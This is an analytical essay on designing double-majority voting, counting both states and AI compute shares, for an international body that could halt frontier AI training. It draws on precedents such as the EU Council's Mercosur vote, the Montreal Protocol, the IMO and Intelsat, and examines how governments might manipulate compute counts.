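The population quota decided whether the EU would approve its trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc. After 25 years of negotiations, the Commission planned to sign in December 2025. France, Poland, Hungary, Austria and Ireland opposed the deal, mostly because their farmers feared cheaper imports, and Belgium planned to abstain because its regional and federal governments could not agree. CAP Reform's *The looming Mercosur tragedy* (2025) pointed out that an abstention also made the quotas harder to reach.

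These six states have about 31% of the population, slightly too little to block. Italy, with about 13%, was undecided and asked for more time. Euronews (2025) called its position pivotal. If Italy had voted no, 20 states would still have supported the agreement, five more than necessary, but those states have only about 55% of the population. The Commission postponed the signing. The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks* reports that the text had failed to win a qualified majority.

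The Commission then offered budgetary and regulatory changes on agriculture to win Italy over. Governments also lowered the threshold for investigating surges in certain farm imports from the Commission's proposed 10% to 5%. The agreement passed on 9 January 2026 with the support of 21 states representing 68.8% of the population, according to *Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven* (Romano, 2026). Nicolai von Ondarza, a researcher at SWP, told Romano it was unusual to take such a significant step with so small a majority.

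If only states had counted, the agreement would have had enough votes in December and Italy would have had little to bargain with. Because the double majority also counts population, Italy, which was undecided and had 13% of the population, could delay the deal for three weeks and obtain concessions, although it had no veto. France, the largest opponent with about 15% of the population, lost. In an AI body where one state held 75% of the compute, no other state would have Italy's leverage in the compute count unless the quota were above 75%.

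The official record is a poor guide to these events. The Council of the European Union's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2026) lists the decisions of 9 January and Hungary's statement against them, but it gives no vote totals. It also covers only what passed, so it omits December's failure, which involved no formal vote.

### What an AI body would lack

Proposals from the Commission need the votes of only 15 states (55%), while other proposals need 20 (72%). The Commission doesn't represent any one government, so a majority in the Council usually can't put its own text to a vote under the lower quota. The higher quota for other proposals suggests that the treaty's drafters saw the Commission's control over proposals as part of the protection for the minority. The 72% quota is therefore a better precedent than the 55% one for an AI body whose members make their own motions.

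The Council also shares power with a directly elected parliament, which adopts most laws jointly with it and must consent to trade agreements. About two weeks after the Council's vote, the European Parliament referred the Mercosur deal to the EU's Court of Justice, which typically takes about two years to rule on such requests, according to DW (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Chanceleres do Mercosul não chegam a acordo sobre divisão de cotas* (2026) reports that the agreement has nevertheless applied provisionally since May. In a dispute over halting AI training, whatever applied provisionally would settle the matter long before a court ruled, because a training run can finish in months.

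A common court matters even more for making outvoted states comply. Trade policy belongs exclusively to the EU, so the new tariffs apply in France and Poland too, and the Commission can take a government that ignores EU law to court. A state that lost a vote on halting a training run would still control the data centre. The Council's voting record shows that governments will accept being outvoted within a legal order they have strong reasons not to leave. It is much weaker evidence that the United States or China would accept being outvoted in a new organisation.

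Populations change slowly, and the figures are public. The Council writes them into its rules of procedure and updates them regularly, as in *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2024/3231* (2024). In Chen and colleagues' tables, Germany's share of the EU's population rose only from 15.9% to 16.2% between 2014 and 2018.

Even these small shifts in population share can change who is able to block a decision. France, the UK and Spain together had just under 35% of the EU's population in 2016 and just over 35% in 2017. They still could not block on their own, because a blocking minority needs at least four members. Shares of AI compute can change much faster, so an AI body would have to expect groups of members to cross its blocking threshold more often.

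## How have bodies that count both states and stakes fared?

The EU Council's population count is an imperfect parallel to counting compute, because population doesn't measure how much of the regulated activity a state carries out. Several other treaties do count that activity or the money behind it, measured by the chemicals a country uses, the ships it registers, or its share of an investment. Governments negotiated these rules in great detail but have hardly ever voted under them.

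### Ozone: counting consumption, then counting groups

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without amending the treaty. Under the original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities in 1988 as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, they must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, provided they represent at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The new limit binds all parties after six months, including those that voted against it.

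Parties that together accounted for more than half of consumption could block a change, as could more than a third of the parties voting. No country consumed half, so none had a veto alone, but a few industrial countries could easily reach that share together.

The protocol also required a double majority to cancel a scheduled cut. From mid-1998 each party had to halve its CFC consumption from the 1986 level, unless two thirds of the parties voting, accounting for two thirds of the consumption, decided otherwise. A deadlock would leave the cut in place, and parties with just over a third of the consumption could block its cancellation. The clause is a precedent for a limit on AI compute that tightens on a schedule. The parties never cancelled the cut, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

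The parties to the Montreal Protocol also replaced the consumption tally. Under *The London Amendment* (1990), published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, a change still needs two thirds of the parties voting, but it now also needs a majority of the developing countries that get ten extra years to comply and a majority of all the other parties.

The amendment does not explain the new rule, but its other provisions suggest a reason. It created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and added their needs to the preamble. China and India had not yet joined. They used few CFCs per person but could have used far more as they grew richer, and counting votes by consumption would have given them little influence over limits on their future use. The new rule also required a majority of the countries paying into the fund.

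Weighting votes by consumption would also have worked badly as the treaty succeeded. Suppose rich countries used 85 units of a chemical and poor countries used 15. Once the rich countries had stopped using it, the poor countries would have held all the consumption-weighted votes during their extra ten years, and could have blocked any faster cut. The 1987 text didn't specify which year's consumption would count, so the parties might have had to argue about that too.

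About 50 of today's 198 parties are outside the developing group, so roughly 25 of them can block a change if everyone votes. The developing countries' separate majority no longer gives them extra power to block, because using it would take about 74 of them, while any 67 parties can already deny a proposal its two-thirds majority. The separate majority mattered more in 1990, when fewer developing countries had joined.

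The parties tightened limits under this procedure at their 1990 and 1992 meetings, according to a United Nations handbook. There seems to be no record of a vote on any such tightening, before or after the rule changed, so parties blocked changes by withholding consensus. A party that disliked the result could leave, but leaving was expensive because the protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it.

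### Shipping: silence counts as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees MARPOL, its main treaty on pollution from ships. Most governments have little reason to hurry a technical rule through their own approval process, so MARPOL treats silence as acceptance of amendments to its technical annexes. Once two thirds of the parties voting adopt an amendment, it takes effect after a set period unless at least a third of the parties object or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

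Suppose the treaty had 100 parties and 40 never replied to letters from the IMO. An amendment that needed written acceptance from two thirds of the parties would fail, because at most 60 would accept. Under the silence rule, the same amendment would take effect unless 34 parties objected. The committee that adopts an amendment can instead require written acceptance from two thirds of the parties, which must together hold half of the tonnage.

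A ship's tonnage counts toward the country where it is registered. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register a little under half of the world's tonnage, so those three and one more large registry could block an amendment by objecting. Blocking one by number of parties would take objections from 36 of the 108 parties to the annex on air pollution. Objections seem never to have reached either threshold.

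The IMO's plan for cutting greenhouse gases from ships, the Net-Zero Framework, stalled before the objection rule could apply. The plan combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The United States, Saudi Arabia and several other countries opposed the price, while the EU and some Pacific island states supported it. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025, by 63 votes to 16, and met again in October to adopt it. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions and extra port fees. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions.

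Adoption would have needed two thirds of the parties voting, so just over a third could have defeated it. The opponents instead won a simple majority for delay, which required more votes. Some of the 57 countries that voted for delay may have been willing to postpone the framework but not to vote it down. The counts aren't directly comparable, because only parties to the annex can vote on adoption and other countries also took part in the vote to adjourn. Still, with that much support for delay, the framework's backers were probably well short of two thirds. Even if they had adopted it, opponents might have been able to gather 36 objections.

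In 2026 the committee sought agreement instead of voting again. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Consensus-Building Process Underway at MPEC Meeting* described its 84th session as an effort to build consensus. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the framework remained largely intact in September despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. A later working group ended without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations now argued that the annex could not cover compulsory payments.

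The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but the regular committee used that day for its own meeting. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that members had by then reopened key provisions of the framework. They agreed only on an outline for a new legal text and will negotiate the text itself in April 2027. Gao reports that under this outline the rules would start in 2029, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would begin in 2030. Members are also considering gentler cuts in the early years.

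A simple majority on a procedural motion blocked the framework, regardless of tonnage, and more than a year of delay then changed its content. If an AI treaty required two majorities to order a halt but only a simple majority to adjourn the meeting, a developer's government could prevent a halt by winning the easier adjournment vote until the training run had finished.

### The Global Environment Facility: states and money

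The Global Environment Facility (GEF) gives grants for environmental projects, mostly in developing countries. When governments restructured it in 1994, donors wanted votes in proportion to money, as at the World Bank, while developing countries wanted equal votes, as at the UN. The compromise was a double majority. If the Council, which runs the fund, can't reach consensus, any member may demand a formal vote. A decision then needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60% of total contributions.

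Donors' votes depend on their total contributions to date, so a donor keeps the votes it has paid for even if it gives little later. Donors that hold more than 40% of contributions can block a decision, and the three or four largest probably hold that much. About 75 of the roughly 185 participating countries could also block one.

Most of the Council's 32 members represent groups of countries. These members cast the votes of all the countries in their group and, unlike IMF directors, may split them if the countries disagree.

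The Council's rules of procedure, adopted in November 1994 and reissued by the Global Environment Facility (2024), include sections on how to hold a vote. In practice the Council makes all its decisions by consensus, according to *Global Environment Facility Fund*, from the fund's evaluation office (GEF IEO). There seems to be no record of a formal vote. A draft decision by the Global Environment Facility (2023) likewise had the Assembly of all participants approve amendments to the founding document by consensus.

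The three or four donors and the 75 countries have therefore never had to use their power to block GEF decisions. The GEF is weak evidence about how a double majority would work for an AI halt. A donor that dislikes a project loses a little money if it goes ahead, and the Council can usually satisfy the donor by changing or dropping the project. A government whose leading company has to stop training has much more at stake, and there may be no smaller version of the decision to offer it.

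### Intelsat: a threshold that fell after sixty days

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, is the model for Forethought's plan for an international AGI project. It tied votes to members' investment in the system and use of it more closely than the other bodies did, and its founders wrote an unusually direct answer to the problem of members blocking decisions.

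The 1964 interim agreement gave each member votes equal to its share of the costs. According to the note *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), the United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75%, Italy 2.2%, and Japan and Switzerland 2% each. Ten smaller members shared the rest.

The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required the system's governing committee to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast settled ordinary questions. The United States could decide these alone, because the other members held only 39 points between them. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the rates that users paid, the supporters' votes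 had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points. The United States could therefore veto these decisions, but it needed at least 12.5 points from other members to pass them.

The 15 European members held 30.5 points, and the other three, Canada, Australia and Japan, held 8.5. If the Europeans voted together, the United States could get only 8.5 of the 12.5 points it needed from other members. After sixty days without a decision, the requirement for some questions fell to 8.5 points, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held. Forethought says the lower threshold was meant to stop the Europeans from blocking indefinitely. They could delay the system for two months, but could stop it only if one of the other three joined them.

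The lower threshold applied only to decisions needed to get the first satellites working: the type of satellite, parts of the budget, particular contracts and launches. The Europeans could still block decisions on rates, new members' shares and most other major questions as long as they stayed united.

New members could weaken that power without any change to the rule. The agreement reserved up to 17% of the shares for them and reduced everyone else's share in proportion. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4%, the United States could get 12.5 points without the Europeans. Even if new members held the full 17%, the American share would be 50.6%, enough to decide ordinary questions alone.

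Forethought also notes that the committee took most decisions without a vote. The American member, a company called Comsat, also managed the system. It recommended which type of satellite to use and which large contracts to sign, so the United States usually made the first proposal and also held a veto.

The permanent agreement of 1971, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), removed the American veto. Votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the system, were now weighted by each member's use of the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A major decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes.

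With 40% of the votes in Intelsat, the United States could stop a proposal from reaching two thirds. But the other governors could still pass it without two thirds of the votes unless any three of them sided with the United States. The EU Council's rule that blocking a proposal takes at least four members has the same effect, but it came more than thirty years later.

In the Assembly of Parties, where governments met, each state had one vote, and major decisions needed two thirds of those voting. Forethought's summary describes the Assembly as voting by double majority, but the double majority applied afterwards, when states ratified an amendment the Assembly had approved. An amendment took effect once two thirds of the states, together holding two thirds of the investment, had ratified it, or once 85% of the states had, whatever their investment. It then bound every member, including those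 that had not ratified.

| Intelsat decision | Rule | Smallest group that could block |
|---|---|---|
| 1964, ordinary | Majority of votes cast | United States; no group without it |
| 1964, major, first sixty days | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | United States; without it, five members, such as Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Italy |
| 1964, some major decisions after sixty days | Largest member's votes plus 8.5 points | United States; without it, seven members, at least one of them from outside Europe |
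| 1971, major Board decisions | Four governors with two thirds of votes, or all but three governors | Four governors with more than a third of the votes |
| 1971, ratifying an amendment | Two thirds of states with two thirds of investment, or 85% of states | More than 15% of states, if they hold more than a third of investment; otherwise more than a third of states |

The 1964 rows assume that every small member joined a group, because only members or groups with at least 1.5% had a seat on the committee.

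States used a double majority of this kind at least once, to bring the 1971 agreement into force. It needed approval from two thirds of the states in the interim agreement, and those states had to hold two thirds of the shares. The agreement would lapse if it did not enter into force within eighteen months of opening for signature. Iran, the Philippines, South Korea, Argentina and Jamaica all submitted their approvals between 12 and 14 December 1972, and the agreement met both conditions on the 14th. After a compulsory wait of sixty days, it took effect on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline. Administrative delays in enough states would have made it lapse, even if no large member had refused to approve it.

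The voting rules also didn't stop members from building satellite systems outside Intelsat. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, but the Assembly could only make recommendations, and the agreement exempted systems built solely for national security. In 1984 the Reagan administration declared that private American systems competing with Intelsat were in the national interest. Other members could not have prevented this by outvoting the United States on the Board. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

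### A third tally: the Binding Triad

Richard Hudson, an American peace campaigner, proposed adding population and money to the UN General Assembly's one-state, one-vote rule. Under his "Binding Triad", a resolution would become binding if it won two thirds of the vote counted in three ways: by state, by share of the world's population, and by share of contributions to the UN's regular budget.

On current figures, no state could block alone, but two pairs could. China and India have about 35% of the world's population, and the United States and China pay about 42% of the budget. The United States, Japan and Germany could also block together, because they pay about 35% of the budget. Blocking by number of states would take 65 of the 193 members.

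The United States can now veto binding Security Council resolutions on its own, but under the Triad it would need China or at least two other large contributors to block one. Changing the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so any of them could also have stopped Hudson's plan, and the UN never adopted it. If an AI body replaced the budget tally with compute, the United States would regain its veto, because it has most of the world's compute.

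A third tally, by population, can also make a rule fairer to states that do badly in the first two. India has one vote as a state and probably a small share of the compute, but about 18% of the world's population. However, a third tally gives states another way to block decisions.

### Do unused votes still shape bargaining?

Consensus can mean trying to agree before a vote, or never voting. Suppose the seven states in Example 1, where A has 55% of the compute, try to agree for sixty days and vote if they fail. If C alone objects, the others can wait and outvote it, so C has reason to settle for a small concession. If A objects, waiting doesn't help the others. If the body never votes, C's objection counts as much as A's. So in a body that works by consensus, the formal voting rule matters only if members believe someone will eventually call a vote.

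Intelsat's founders evidently believed that voting thresholds would affect bargaining, because they set the lower threshold at exactly the share held by Canada, Australia and Japan. The committee usually decided without votes, which may be because the Europeans knew when their power to block would run out, or simply because members mostly agreed. The EU's trade agreement with Mercosur is better evidence that thresholds affect bargaining, because Italy won concessions before a vote by withholding support needed to meet the population threshold.

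The shipping talks support the same conclusion. After the October 2025 vote showed how many states wanted delay, the framework's supporters accepted a later start and began to discuss smaller early cuts. They might have made similar concessions without a vote, since they needed the opponents' ports and fleets to apply the rules, but the vote made clear that they could not go ahead alone.

Forethought cites a 1980 article which found that organisations with weighted voting also operate with the most consensus. This makes sense if members can predict the result of a vote and so don't need to hold it. The article attributes the pattern partly to these organisations' narrow functions and objective criteria, so the voting rule may not be the cause. Forethought also cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, who tended to rate those with consensus rules as worse at solving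 problems. This suggests that the formal rule makes some difference, though the survey measured opinions, not results.

The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, suggests that voting rules may not drive bargaining. Its parties replaced their voting rule in 1990 and continued to tighten limits by consensus. If the rule had been driving the bargaining, tightening limits might have become noticeably harder or easier. However, the new rule arrived together with the fund and new members, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

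The GEF's Council seems never to have held a vote, even though any member can demand one. Either isolated objectors give way because they expect to lose, or the other members accommodate them to avoid a vote. Both would produce the same record of unanimous decisions, but only the second would make the 60% quotas irrelevant.

The IMO's decision not to vote in December 2026 is the clearest evidence that a formal rule can lose its force. Gao reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and certification. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries supported the framework's core design and that differences with a handful of countries thwarted progress. If so, a group too small to defeat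 the framework in a vote delayed it. But the institute wanted the framework to pass, and 57 countries had voted for delay a year earlier, so the opposition may have been larger than a handful.

Dominguez's problem would be more severe for an AI body, because halting a training run depends on the government that controls the data centre. Members might avoid outvoting that government even when the rule allowed it. They could at least keep the talks from outlasting the training run by suspending the run while they negotiated or by setting a vote date in the treaty, much as Intelsat's founders fixed the day on which the threshold would fall.

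## How would compute be counted, and could the rule be gamed?

Intelsat's agreement listed every member's share, so its founders could set a threshold at exactly the share that three members held. An AI treaty would start without such a list. The most detailed public estimates of compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Under all of these estimates, the United States could very probably block a decision alone at any quota from 50% to 85%. Whether China could do so depends on what the treaty counts.

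### Which states would have a veto

According to Epoch AI, the United States contained about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China contained 15%. Its newer *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to work out where the chips went, estimates the American share of the compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, counting China's domestically made chips.

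Counting by owner gives a similar result. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and other American companies own some of the rest. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate China's share at around 11%, measured by electrical power.

Counting chips gives a different result from counting compute. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of its compute, because China relies on less powerful chips.

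A member has a veto if the other members together cannot meet the quota. The table assumes that the treaty requires at least the stated share for quotas above 50% and more than half for a simple majority.

| What the body counts | US share | China's share | Veto at 50%, two thirds or 75% | Veto at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | US | US, with China on the borderline |
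| Compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | US | US |
| Compute by owner | more than 71% | about 11% | US | US |
| Number of chips | not reported | about 18% | US, very probably | US and China |

With an 85% threshold, China would therefore have a veto if the body counted chips, but not if it counted their computing power. No third state is close to a veto on any measure.

The choice of measure also determines whether the United States can pass the compute tally alone. It meets a two-thirds quota on every estimate of compute, but at 75% it falls three points short on the customs figures. If the body counted only recent purchases, the United States would also meet the 75% quota, because 何 puts its share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

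By the customs figures, states other than the United States have 28% of the compute. At an 85% quota, China and any states with a little more than 5% between them could block a decision without the United States. At 75%, China would need nearly all the other non-US states to join it, and below about 72%, even all of them together could not block.

How compute is measured matters most in a body that the United States refuses to join. If every other country joined, China would hold 60% of the members' compute on the 2025 cluster figures (15 of the remaining 25 percentage points), enough to decide the compute vote alone under a simple majority. On the newer figures it would hold 36% (10 of 28), enough to block a proposal that needs two thirds of compute but not one that needs a simple majority.

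These shares may shift again. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will hold about 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the US 11%. The United States would then hold about 69%, barely enough to meet a two-thirds quota alone, and China would again be on the borderline of a veto under an 85% quota.

### The reason to count compute at all

A halt fails if the governments that control the chips refuse to apply it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. Counting compute is meant to ensure that a halt passes only when the governments that could defeat it have agreed.

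Shares of world compute are an imperfect measure of a state's ability to defy a halt. With 10%, China could not block a halt at any of the four quotas, yet it could defeat one within months by refusing to comply. A state can defy a halt once it has enough compute for one frontier training run. Compute above that threshold brings more votes but little extra ability to defy the body. Most states are far below the threshold. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation.

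A drafter could replace compute shares with a threshold and give one vote in the second tally to each state that hosts a cluster large enough for frontier training. China and the United States would then count equally. But a state that wanted a vote would have a reason to build the kind of cluster the body exists to restrain.

### Location, owner or user

If an American company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and rents it to a Chinese developer, its compute could count towards any of the three countries, because each government has some control over it. The Emirati government can send inspectors to the building or cut its power, the American government can give orders to the owner, and the Chinese government can give orders to the developer.

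Counting by location and counting by ownership can give very different results, as Liu and Turobov (2026) show in *AI supply chain country report*. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but activities on Swiss territory account for only one. Vietnamese companies have one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither location nor ownership alone establishes government control.

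Ownership is the easiest of the three to disguise. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, describes Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, and its network of owners may have ties to China. If votes depended on who owned the compute, a government could set up similar companies so that its compute counted as another country's, much as shipowners register their ships in Liberia or Panama.

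Counting compute by user comes closest to measuring who trains the models, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they use (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). It would also be the hardest count to maintain. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was still trying to map how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. Rental contracts can be short, so a government could raise its share by having its companies rent extra capacity in the week of the count.

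Counting compute by location best suits a vote on a halt, because a halt has to be carried out where the chips are. But it gives votes to governments that merely host foreign companies. It also gives companies a reason to move chips to friendly countries, and a much stronger one if the treaty limits the largest member's share.

### Which unit

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of work. Using this unit would stop a state from gaining votes by buying many weak chips. But the conversion depends on the task, because chips differ in more than one way. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) compares two measures of the same chip sales. The world's raw compute grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. A body that used the second measure would give more weight to the newest chips,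 and so to the states that can buy them.

Counting compute by electrical power would probably favor states with older, less efficient chips, which draw more power for the same work. Power use is easier to check from outside, but a state could gain votes by keeping inefficient machines running.

Whichever unit the treaty uses, some members can change other members' shares. China depends partly on foreign chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. The United States could therefore reduce China's votes by tightening export controls. No government in the EU Council can shrink another member's population like this. China would have good reason to reject a tally that its main rival could adjust.

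### Installed chips or chips in use

Chips can exist for months before anyone uses them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. The H200 matches the H100 in raw speed, and Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's total would therefore be almost a third higher if the rule counted stored chips as well as running ones.

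Counting installed chips is safer than counting only chips in use, even though it includes chips in warehouses and so rewards stockpiling. If the treaty counted only chips in use, a government could run pointless calculations to keep its votes, and a state that obeyed a halt and switched its machines off would lose influence over when the halt ended.

### Whom to believe

Members could report their own compute totals, but trade records suggest that some would be badly wrong. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling past American export controls.

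Outside estimates of the smuggling vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If China's 11% includes smuggled chips, declaring none of them would cut its share to about 8%.

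Declaring smuggled chips would give a government more votes, but it would also confirm the smuggling and open the sites to inspection. At 8% or 11%, China has no veto at any quota up to 85%, so it would gain little by declaring them. A state whose hidden chips would lift it over a blocking threshold would have a much stronger reason to declare them, and perhaps to claim chips it doesn't have.

The body could choose to count only chips that inspectors have seen. Members that wanted votes would then have to open their data centres, which would also help the body enforce a halt. But inspectors would need to visit far more than the largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the capacity of more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, equals only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

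Counting chips at the factory might be easier. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chip plants, AI chips and data centres, with representatives of each major bloc watching production. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI can trace them in customs data. Huawei's domestic production would need separate inspection, and Beijing might object to a vote count that relied on Taiwanese records.

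A government could still give up its compute votes to avoid inspection. It would keep its chips, so the compute tally would leave out a state that could make a halt fail.

### Fixed or updated shares

Compute grows so quickly that any fixed count soon becomes outdated. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, compute that existed on the counting date will make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two.

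A fixed base year would protect early leaders from newcomers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build data centres, mainly because projects there move fastest. They estimate that India would rise from fifth to second if it could build a year faster. A state in India's position would object to shares fixed before its data centres opened.

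If compute counts were updated regularly, members could gain votes by building more compute, even though the body exists partly to slow AI development. A halt on training that still let companies buy chips would not remove this incentive. A government that opposed the halt could keep adding compute until it had enough votes to end it.

For most states, the extra incentive that votes create to build compute is probably small compared with the commercial one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, so companies already have strong reasons to build quickly. With an 85% quota, a state can block a decision alone once its share of the vote passes 15%, so growing from 4% to 6% would rarely change a result, while growing from 14% to 16% would give the state a veto.

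China would find it hard to reach that threshold from 10%. If everyone else's compute grew 2.6 times in a year, China's would have to grow more than fourfold. The incentive to race for votes would be strongest after China had already caught up a little, and a race is most dangerous when the two leaders are close.

### Recruiting, splitting and buying states

States are easier to count than compute, but a vote by state is not necessarily harder to manipulate. The best-documented case is the International Whaling Commission, where each member has one vote. Opponents of whaling recruited new members in the years before the Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan, which wanted commercial whaling to resume, later gave fisheries aid to small Caribbean, Pacific and West African states that joined and voted with it. In 2001 a Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu,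 told an Australian broadcaster that development aid was one of Japan's two main tools for winning support and that there was nothing wrong with this. Japan's government denied buying votes.

In 2006 Japan's side won a 33 to 32 vote for a declaration that the moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The moratorium stayed in force because lifting it needed three quarters of the votes.

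A group needs to recruit far fewer friendly states to block a proposal than to pass one. Suppose 12 of 50 members oppose a halt, which needs the votes of two thirds of the states. If every member votes, the opponents could block it by recruiting eight friendly states. They would need to recruit 64 to pass a proposal of their own over the objections of the other 38 members.

A government can also gain votes by having parts of its territory admitted as separate members. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus, two of its republics, and so had three votes in the General Assembly. The European Union raises the same problem without any intent to manipulate. When it votes for its members at the World Trade Organization, it casts one vote for each EU member state that belongs to the organisation.

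In an AI body of 50 states that included all 27 EU members, those 27 could win the state vote on their own. If the EU counted as one member, the body would have 24 members and the EU would need 12 allies. The compute tally would be the same either way as long as the EU states voted together. The United States and China would therefore want the EU to count once, and the EU states would want to keep their 27 votes.

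Money can also influence the votes of existing members. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. This suggests that governments are willing to pay for votes, though it doesn't prove a bargain over any particular one.

A double majority stops a government from buying the whole decision through the state tally, since the votes of states with no data centres add nothing to the compute tally. But it still favours rich members. A state with most of the compute already controls one tally and can use aid to win the other, while small states that win the state tally can't buy the three quarters of the world's AI chips they would need to win the compute tally.

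### What the remedies cost

A treaty could limit the compute leader by capping its share of the votes, as Intelsat did in 1971. Suppose no state may hold more than 40% of the compute votes, and the other members divide the rest in proportion to their compute. The table starts from the customs figures, and its last row assumes that American companies have moved 20 of their country's 72 points to an ally that had no compute before.

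| Compute votes | US | Ally | China | Others | Veto at 50% | Veto at two thirds or 75% | Veto at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 72% | 0% | 10% | 18% | US | US | US |
| Cap of 40% | 40% | 0% | 21% | 39% | None | US | US and China |
| Cap of 40%, chips moved to ally | 40% | 25% | 12.5% | 22.5% | None | US | US and ally |

The cap gives China a veto under an 85% threshold, but moving the chips to an American ally transfers that veto to the ally. It also gives the United States and its ally a combined 65% of the votes. Counting compute by owner would prevent this but would encourage companies to hide ownership. The United States also has little reason to accept a cap, since it could refuse to join.

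Fixed shares with reviews every few years would reduce day-to-day manoeuvring. The first count should use a past date, because announcing a future one would encourage states to rush to build computing capacity. At each review, the body could average several yearly counts. If a state's share jumped from 10% to 16% just before the review, a three-year average would rise only to 12%.

But reviews can fail when the members that would lose votes must approve them. IMF members agreed on a redistribution of votes in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress delayed approval for years. An AI treaty could make new shares take effect automatically unless both majorities rejected them, but members would then be committing to figures they hadn't seen.

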